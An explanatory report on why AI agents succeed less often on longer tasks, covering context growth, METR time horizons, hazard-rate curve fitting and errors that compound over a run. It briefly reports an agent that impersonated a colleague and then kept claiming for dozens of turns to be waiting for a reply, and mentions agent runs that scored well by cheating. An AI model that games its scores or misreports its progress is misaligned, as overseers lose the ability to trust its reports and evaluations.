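# Why AI agents fail on longer tasks, and how far checks by other models reduce their errors

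## What an agent does during a long task

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses the next action. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". People use agents to repair software, search the web and operate desktop programs. Agents finish short jobs more reliably than long ones, and a common remedy is to have other models check their work.

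### One repair job, step by step

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded eight models working on 500 real software faults. They traced one run in detail, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a fault in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The model planned first, and at step 10 it read a test file and wrote a reproducer, a short script that triggers the fault on demand. At step 17 it wrote a debugging script, at step 23 it ran tests and wrote a script to verify the repair, and at step 28 it ran tests again and cleaned up its files. It summarized the fix at step 31. Across all its runs, the model spent about 34% of its steps editing and debugging code, 30% searching and reading it, and 17% testing. The rest were planning at the start and cleaning up at the end.

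*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single step of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt, the text sent to the model. It contains general instructions, a list of tools, the folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to print a file's contents. The software executes any tool call, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop stops when the model returns a message without a tool call.

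The model only produces text requesting actions, such as opening a file or running a test. The surrounding software, called the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), allows or blocks each request. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness. This is sensible because the same model can do better or worse with a different harness.

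One pass through the loop is a step. Bai and colleagues call it a "round" and other researchers call it a "turn", but Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which could include hundreds of tool calls.

### What the model has in front of it

Models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can handle in one call. According to *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026), context windows grew from about 128,000 tokens to a million with Google's Gemini 1.5 in 2024. Google's marketing equated a million tokens with more than 700,000 words, or 30,000 lines of code.

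Attention is the computation through which earlier text influences the next token. For each new token, the model calculates a weight for every earlier token, and text with a larger weight contributes more to the result. When a model writes a call to a function defined forty pages earlier in its input, it will probably get the call right only if the definition receives enough weight relative to the rest of the text. Anthropic points out that n tokens form n² pairwise relationships, so an input ten times as long contains a hundred times as many. Its engineers use the metaphor of an "attention budget" that each added token depletes. Models use their input measurably less accurately as it grows, an effect called context rot.

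And in an agent it does grow. The page for mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, on PyPI (the public index of Python packages) describes a completely linear history, in which every step just appends to the messages for the next one. If the first prompt holds *a* tokens and each step adds *b*, the input at step *k* is

*a* + *b*(*k* − 1).

With invented round figures, *a* = 10,000 and *b* = 2,000, the input fills a 128,000-token window at step 60 and a million-token window at step 496. The amount of text that the model processes over the whole run grows faster still, because each call includes all the earlier text again. Over *n* steps it comes to

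*an* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2,

which is about 3 million tokens for 50 steps and 11 million for 100.

The model retains nothing from one call to the next. Training fixed its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they do not change during the run. Codex therefore sends the conversation so far with every call, including the model's own earlier reasoning. Providers cache the unchanged beginning of a prompt, but this only saves computation and gives the model no extra memory.

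A model can't access anything outside its input unless a tool can fetch it, so agents write notes to files. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude kept written tallies of its progress while playing Pokémon, including one that covered 1,234 game steps. After the scaffold cleared its input, Claude read the notes and continued playing. Scaffolds can also replace a long history with a summary when the context window is nearly full, which is called compaction. A new session still starts empty. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handles this with a progress file that a first agent creates and later sessions read and update.

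The input that serves as an agent's memory can also contain false information. Breunig's favourite example is another Pokémon game, this one played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 1996 version a guard lets the player pass in return for lemonade, and in a 2004 remake he wants tea. Gemini was playing the 1996 version but repeatedly acted as if it needed the tea, and spent many hours trying to find it. Breunig uses the term context poisoning for cases where a wrong item enters the input and the model cannot stop acting on it.

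### Human time, steps and input length

People call a task "long" for at least three reasons: a skilled human would need a long time for it, the agent takes many steps, or the model's input becomes large. Time, steps and input size often increase together, so they are easy to treat as one thing.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, defines a task's length as the time it takes a person. Its best-known figure, the time horizon, is the task length at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The figure represents an amount of serial human labour, as METR (2026) put it in a note on the measure's limits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the common misreading that it is how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer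 actions. They often write code in one go and need to look up less.

METR also counts a task as long only if its parts depend on each other. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. Likewise, finding a few facts in ten million words of text is not a long task in METR's sense, despite the size of the input. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

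Models can take very different numbers of steps on the same tasks, so step counts are not a reliable measure of how long those tasks would take a person. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same 100 software tasks, five times each. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps per run and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160, but the difference between their scores (63.7% and 67.3%) was too small to distinguish from chance. Taking more steps did not always take more time. Gemini 3.8 Flash took the most steps (a median of 166) in 40 minutes, while Qwen 3.8 Max took 137 steps in 100 minutes. Within each model, longer runs did not score clearly better or worse than shorter ones.

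Part of that spread may come from the tools, since each model worked through its own provider's interface. What counts as a step also varies. In one configuration in *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computer interfaces, a single step can include up to four actions. *Into the Unknown* (2026) set nine agents to work on open research problems. The agent that ran longest recorded the fewest steps, partly because scaffolds count steps differently. Comparisons of step counts are most reliable within one model and one scaffold.

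Human time is also only a rough guide to how much text an agent processes. Bai and colleagues compared experts' estimates of how long each repair would take with the number of tokens agents used on it. The two rankings agreed only modestly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.32 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. These token counts are totals for a run, so they depend on both the length of the input and the number of steps, because the same text is counted again at every step.

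Another reason to be cautious about measuring task length in steps is that failure itself produces steps. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 actions, only two changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. So if failed runs contain more steps, the extra steps may well be a result of the failure. Measuring a task by the time a human takes to do it avoids this problem, because the agent can't affect that time.

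The time a task takes a person does not determine how hard it is for an agent. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where agents operate a desktop from occasional screenshots, tasks that took people longer also took agents more steps, but human time did not fully predict success. Such agents do not reliably close a moving pop-up window, a task people find effortless.

### What concentration means for a model

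Given the same input in the sixth hour of a task as in the first minute, a model would produce the same range of outputs with the same probabilities. Anthropic's engineers write that models, "like humans, lose focus". That is a fair description of the behaviour, but the cause must be the input rather than fatigue. By the sixth hour, the input is longer and full of the agent's own earlier work.

For a model, concentration can then mean getting steps right as often late in the run as at the start, or continuing to follow the instructions it received at the beginning. An experimenter can observe both. The tasks of Vrdoljak and colleagues, for example, included an instruction not to modify existing tests. An agent that complies for 149 steps and edits a test at step 150 has lost concentration in the second sense, while one that edits a test at step 5 has simply disobeyed.

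Measuring accuracy over a run takes more care, because the steps of a real job are not equally hard. Late in the Astropy run the model was tidying up files, which is easier than diagnosing a fault, so a fair comparison has to set early steps against late steps of the same difficulty. Bad behaviour late in a run can also result from earlier errors. The agent that waited for Alex Turner made its decisive errors before it started waiting, although it looks like an agent that gradually lost track of its task.

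An agent can fail at long tasks even if its error rate doesn't rise as the task goes on. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time independently of the others, it finishes the task about 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it finishes about 61% of the time. Halving the error rate makes a large difference, which is the argument for having other models look for errors.

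Such checks come in three main kinds. In a vote, several models answer the same question separately and the most common answer is used. In a debate, the models read one another's answers and arguments and may revise their own before a final answer is reached. In a review, one model inspects another's work and reports the errors it finds.

The first remaining question is why agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and how much of the decline occurs because agents become more error-prone as they work, rather than because longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. The second is how many of an agent's errors other models remove through votes, debates and reviews.

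## Task length and the chance of success

If an agent's error rate stays the same throughout a task, its success rate falls exponentially with task length. A steeper fall would suggest that agents deteriorate as they work, while a gentler one would suggest that they become more reliable after the early part of the task. Several researchers have tried to find out which pattern holds by fitting curves to success rates, nearly always with data from METR.

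### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR first establishes how long each task takes people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for quality.

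The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project when they start each task. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might finish much sooner.

The agent then attempts each task several times. METR now launches six independent runs per task, with a limit on tokens and time. *METR Time Horizons*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists about eight runs per task. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent scored well by cheating.

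Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. One can write it as

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls. The odds of success are then (*T*₅₀/*t*)^β. If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the odds are even on a two-hour task, two to one in the agent's favour on a one-hour task (67%), and two to one against on a four-hour task (33%). Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, at the length where the odds are four to one.

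An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of tasks.

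### Current values and how firm they are

METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The figure for Mythos is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. Finding the point where a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks that it fails, and few of these were left. METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228, in Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 version of the task suite. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the others.

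Estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the larger suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

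Critics have also objected to the human times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and that the tasks are too contrived to represent real software work. The first complaint can be partly checked by recalculating the horizons under different assumptions about the human times, as ErnestScribbler (2026) did in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong. METR averages only successful attempts, and taking the failed ones into account raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which makes sense because an error in the human times shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction. ErnestScribbler could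 not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could make even the doubling time wrong.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

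The horizons can also be far shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, and 35% of their four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the difference from METR's figures may come from how task length is measured, because an expert in a particular field can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR timed. But Naam finds that extrapolations of METR's trend exceed the two companies' figures by factors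 of 41 and 33.

### A half-life for agents

The simplest account of why success falls with length came from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. That is, for each minute of work (measured in human time), the chance of failing is the same, provided that the agent has not failed already. This gives

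success = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

A constant hazard would arise if a task consisted of many subtasks, each with an independent chance of failure, and the agent had to succeed at all of them. The arithmetic is the same as for a hundred steps, each with a 99% chance of success, but with minutes in place of steps. A constant hazard would mean that agents get neither better nor worse during a task and, as Ord points out, that they recover poorly from mistakes, since one failed subtask fails the whole task.

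Under the model, the horizon for any success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The factor is 0.32 at 80%, about 1/7 at 90%, and about 1/70 at 99%. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Kwa and colleagues had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. The exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two.

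If horizons double every seven months, as they had when Ord was writing, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years.

People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant half-life would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, only 0.4% would succeed at 12 hours (Ord's paper has 6.25%, apparently an arithmetic slip). Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. He also suggested that the slower decline may arise because the human curve combines people of different abilities, since a combination of exponential curves falls more slowly than a single one.

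### A hazard rate that seems to fall

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows the hazard rate to change. This is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the failure of machine parts. One can write it as

success = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*).

If the shape parameter *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does when a machine part wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

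Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model and for people. It was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but their shape parameter was no closer to the human value. The table shows how much the shape matters for agents or people with the same 50% horizon.

| Shape *k* | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
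|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 | 74% | 50% | 31% |

A low shape is therefore an advantage on very long tasks and a disadvantage on short ones.

This persuaded Ord to give up his earlier hypothesis and accept, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that agents' hazard rates fall during a task. He was convinced by the shape parameter, which was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one. He had expected it to have a more human-like shape parameter, but it did not.

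Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks show a similarly gentle decline as the tasks get longer. If the risk of failure were constant over time, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so a 46% rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would fall to about 21%. OpenAI reports 35%. The figures for March were 23% and 13%, compared with the 5% that a constant risk would give for the longer tasks. But these task lengths are estimates, and errors in them would flatten the curve by counting some short tasks as long and some long tasks as short.

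Hamilton concluded that models get better as they go on, rather than accumulating errors and getting worse. This claim is stronger than the fit supports. The Weibull curve did better than the log-logistic for seven language models and worse for seven others. Hamilton also acknowledged that a task's difficulty and the time it takes a human are very hard to tell apart in METR's data. If long tasks are easier per minute than short ones, success will fall gently as tasks get longer, even if no agent improves during a task.

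### How long a task an agent can do 99% of the time

A 50% success rate is too low for much useful work. Marcus makes this objection to METR's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and notes that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. One or two broken tasks could also distort the result. Estimating a 99% horizon therefore requires extrapolation, and the estimate depends on the choice of curve.

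Mythos has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or 960 minutes. If the hazard is constant, its 99% horizon is 960 × 0.0145, or about 14 minutes. But a constant hazard also implies an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, while METR's figure is 3.1 hours. A Weibull curve fits both the 50% and 80% figures if (3.1/16)^*k* = 0.32, so *k* is 0.69. Its 99% horizon is 960 × 0.0145^(1/0.69), or about 2 minutes. A log-logistic curve fits both figures if (3.1/16)^β = 1/4, so β is 0.84. It reaches 99% where (*t*/960)^β = 1/99, at about 4 minutes.

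| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 16 h | 5.2 h | 14 min |
| Weibull, matched at 80% | 16 h | 3.1 h | 2 min |
| Log-logistic, matched at 80% | 16 h | 3.1 h | 4 min |

The 3.1 hours is not evidence for the log-logistic curve, because METR calculated both horizons from a single fitted curve of that kind. The curve would pass through both points even if it described the agent badly. The calculation is also not much use unless the 80% figure is accurate. If the 80% horizon of Mythos is 4 hours, as Naam says, the 99% horizon would be about 5 minutes on the Weibull curve and 10 minutes on the log-logistic.

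The two curves differ by more than the factor of two in the table, because forcing them through the same points brings them closer together. Ord reports that when each curve is free to fit all the data, the Weibull 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the log-logistic one. Typical values for each curve illustrate the gap. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 puts the 99% horizon at about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, while a log-logistic curve with β equal to 1 puts it at 1/99. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 99% horizon is about 50 seconds on the Weibull curve and almost 10 minutes on the log-logistic one.

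Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The Weibull curve is also doubtful for very short tasks. With a shape of 0.37 and a 50% point of 1.5 hours, it would give skilled people a 99% horizon of about six hundredths of a second. The process that produces the human curve at middle lengths can't extend to tasks that short. Hamilton estimates that observing the difference between the curves directly, at failure rates around 0.01%, would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

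Extrapolating to tasks of a few minutes has a further problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and then rises roughly steadily. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the 99% horizons calculated above lie between 2 and 30 minutes, so if difficulty barely changes over that range, a small difference in reliability could move a 99% horizon from one end of it to the other.

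### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths rather than following one task from beginning to end, so it can decline gradually even if the hazard is constant within every task.

To see why, suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, and that the hazard is constant within each kind, with a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks.

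| Task length | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 93% | 87% | 76% | 57% |
| Success on hard tasks | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Average | 72% | 56% | 41% | 29% |

The average success rate falls from 56% at two hours to 41% at four hours, rather than to the 31% that a constant hazard would give, because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, which the agent fails at a lower rate. No agent in this example becomes more reliable as it works, but somebody who saw only the bottom row would think that agents do.

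Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce METR's curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. Likewise, a Weibull fit with a shape below 1 gives only a lower limit for the shape within tasks. Hamilton's estimate of 0.6 is compatible with a true within-task shape of 0.6, 1 or 2, and more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

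β is 1 or less exactly when a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. For Mythos, the 80% horizon is about 0.19 of the 50% horizon, so β is below 1 and the hazard could be falling, constant or rising.

Tasks of the same length clearly differ in how hard they are for agents, so the mixture is more than a theoretical possibility. GPT-5's record of thirds is one sign of this. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found another across METR's data, where repeated runs of a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent.

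Zhao also cites work by Jonas Moss, who allowed for the possibility that a task is easier or harder than its human completion time suggests. The 80% horizon can then be the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of typical difficulty, or on tasks picked at random, some of which could be unusually hard. The two horizons differ by about a factor of ten. A user who doesn't know in advance whether a task is typical needs the second one.

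### Running the same task again

Repeated runs of the same task provide information that METR's curve leaves out. If the hazard within a task is constant, the chance that two separate runs of a four-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of an equally hard eight-hour task succeeds. In both cases the agent has to get through eight hours without failing. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In the example above, two runs of the same four-hour task both succeed 57% of the time if it's easy and 0.4% of the time if it's hard. The average is 29%, which is also the success rate for single runs of eight-hour tasks.

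If the hazard rises during a task, an agent is more likely to fail in the second half of an eight-hour task, once it gets there, than in the first. Two four-hour runs are then more likely to both succeed than one eight-hour run is to succeed, and they are equivalent to a single run on a task less than twice as long. If the hazard falls, the equivalent task is more than twice as long. Comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two therefore shows whether the hazard rises or falls. Zhao measures the distance between the curves in doublings of task length. The distance is 1 if the hazard is constant, less than 1 if it rises, and more than 1 if it falls. In the Weibull model, the distance is 1/*k*.

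Zhao applied this to the individual runs in METR's two public releases, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. No model in either release had a 95% interval entirely above 1, so the data provide no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, though they don't rule it out.

For some leading models, the estimates suggest a rising hazard. In the older release, all five models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) had intervals entirely below 1. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At that estimate, GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a task as to succeed once at a task 1.23 times as long. Under a constant hazard, the longer task would have to be twice as long.

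In the newer release, the answer depends on where the human times came from. Nine of the ten leading models had intervals below 1 when Zhao used all the tasks. None did when he used only the tasks that METR had timed on people, or only those with estimated times, though he could test just six of the ten on the latter. Smaller samples give wider intervals, but the estimates also rose. The median across all the models he could analyse was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones (the last covers fewer models). Zhao suggests that combining different kinds of task, or errors in the human times, might explain the differences, but he could not establish which.

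A separate analysis of the same runs gives a similar average. When Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, whose figures Zhao cites, required four successes out of four, the 50% horizon became about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. A constant hazard would have made it four times shorter.

All this depends on assumptions that can't be verified from METR's data. The most worrying is that runs of the same task are independent. If several runs start together, they may share a server fault, or the model may produce almost identical output each time. Such runs agree more often than independent runs would, which makes the hazard seem to rise. Zhao tried to avoid this problem by comparing only runs from different batches that started at least an hour apart. The five older results held up, as did three of the five he could check in the newer release. But anything that affects every batch would still distort the results.

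The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that METR's decisions about which tasks to run again are unrelated to the results, and that the log-logistic curve correctly describes how success falls with length.

Even if all of that holds, the hazard can be said to rise *within* a task only if we assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is like a complete one-hour task. That assumption could easily be false, because a one-hour task might be a small repair, while the first hour of an eight-hour task might be spent working out how a large system fits together. Zhao therefore offers two readings of the result. Agents may become more likely to fail as they go on, for example because their errors compound. Or tasks may become difficult for agents faster than they become long for people, in which case the hazard need not change during a run.

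The second reading seems at least as plausible, given how often repeated runs agree. Suppose an agent always solves certain tasks and never solves the others. Two runs would both succeed exactly as often as one, so the distance between the curves would be zero. In the Weibull model, this is the most extreme rising hazard possible, but the agent might just lack knowledge that the failed tasks require.

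Researchers have to observe the same task at several lengths to separate the two readings. Zhao proposes stopping a task at successive points and running each shortened version many times. Researchers could also insert errors and see whether the agent recovers or goes on to make more.

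## Errors that build up over a long run

METR's data do not settle whether an agent's error rate changes as it works. Artificial tasks that repeat one simple operation are better for testing this because their steps are about equally hard.

### The arithmetic of repeated steps

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. It gets through two steps with probability *p*², three with *p*³, and *n* with

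success = *p*^*n*.

To find the number of steps at which success has fallen to some rate *s*, set *p*^*n* equal to *s* and take logarithms:

*n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of completing 693 steps. For an 80% chance of success, the limits fall to 22 and 223 steps. These figures assume that the chance of failure is the same at every step, as Ord's constant hazard model does for every minute.

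When the error rate is small, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement of half a percentage point therefore extends the horizon much more for a model that is already accurate. Raising accuracy from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step to the 50% horizon, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this formula to argue that AI progress can look slower than it is. For the 50% horizon to grow from 100 steps to 200, 400 and 800, accuracy per step has to rise from 99.31% to 99.65%, 99.83% and 99.91%. On a test of single steps, the model would seem to have almost stopped improving. They took their simplifying assumptions from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who had presented a much gloomier view in 2023 on a slide titled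 "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The same arithmetic supports both views, and which is right depends on how close to 100% the accuracy per step can get.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. If accuracy falls, the model will fail sooner than the formula predicts. If the model repaired half its errors before they did any harm, its horizon would double.

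### Keeping a running total

To test the first assumption, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word stands for −64, the right answer is −7.

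Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, attempted this task. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result.

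Accuracy on the first turn is a slightly high baseline, because the total starts at zero and there is nothing to add. But accuracy kept falling on later turns, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. So the assumption of constant accuracy fails on this task.

Models did almost perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy fell slowly, and it fell faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn, so a test of single steps would have missed most of the difference between them.

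### Planting mistakes in the history

Accuracy might fall because the input gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They varied only the share of wrong answers and kept the history the same length.

Models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone does some harm. This loss was smaller in larger models, and three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters) were close to perfect. Accuracy fell further as more wrong answers were added to the history, even in the very large models. The researchers use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to err more when its input contains its own earlier errors.

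A plausible cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which after a list of wrong totals may be with another wrong total. The same tendency makes models good at following examples in a prompt. Larger models are better at continuing a pattern, which may be why making models larger does not remove the effect.

However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's unbroken runs were so short. Under this scoring, a run ends at the first mistake, and until then the model has no mistakes in its history to condition on. Something else, such as the growing input, must have kept the runs short. Self-conditioning matters on tasks that can still succeed after a mistake, as most real work can, because it makes further mistakes more likely. A programmer's agent can recover from one bad edit, but is less likely to if that edit leads to five more.

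There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs from three existing benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated their earlier mistakes until they failed. They estimated that about 20% of failures looked like self-conditioning in GAIA (questions that need research and tools), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are weak evidence, since an agent that doesn't know how to do a task will also repeat its mistakes, and nobody reran these tasks with the mistakes removed.

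### What reasoning before each answer changes

Qwen3 models did not show self-conditioning when they were allowed to write out reasoning before each answer, as reinforcement learning had trained them to do. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Another possibility is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts fresh each turn. The written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which is consistent with both explanations.

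Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not stop them from getting worse as errors accumulated in a history that contained worked reasoning. Removing old turns from the input helped, but this task is unusually suited to that remedy because a model needs only the latest total from the history.

The researchers also told models to recheck the previous total on every turn and correct it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the rechecking filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking Qwen3 models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck itself.

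Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one go. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With it, the best models handled hundreds or thousands.

| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Error rate per step that the formula implies |
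|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
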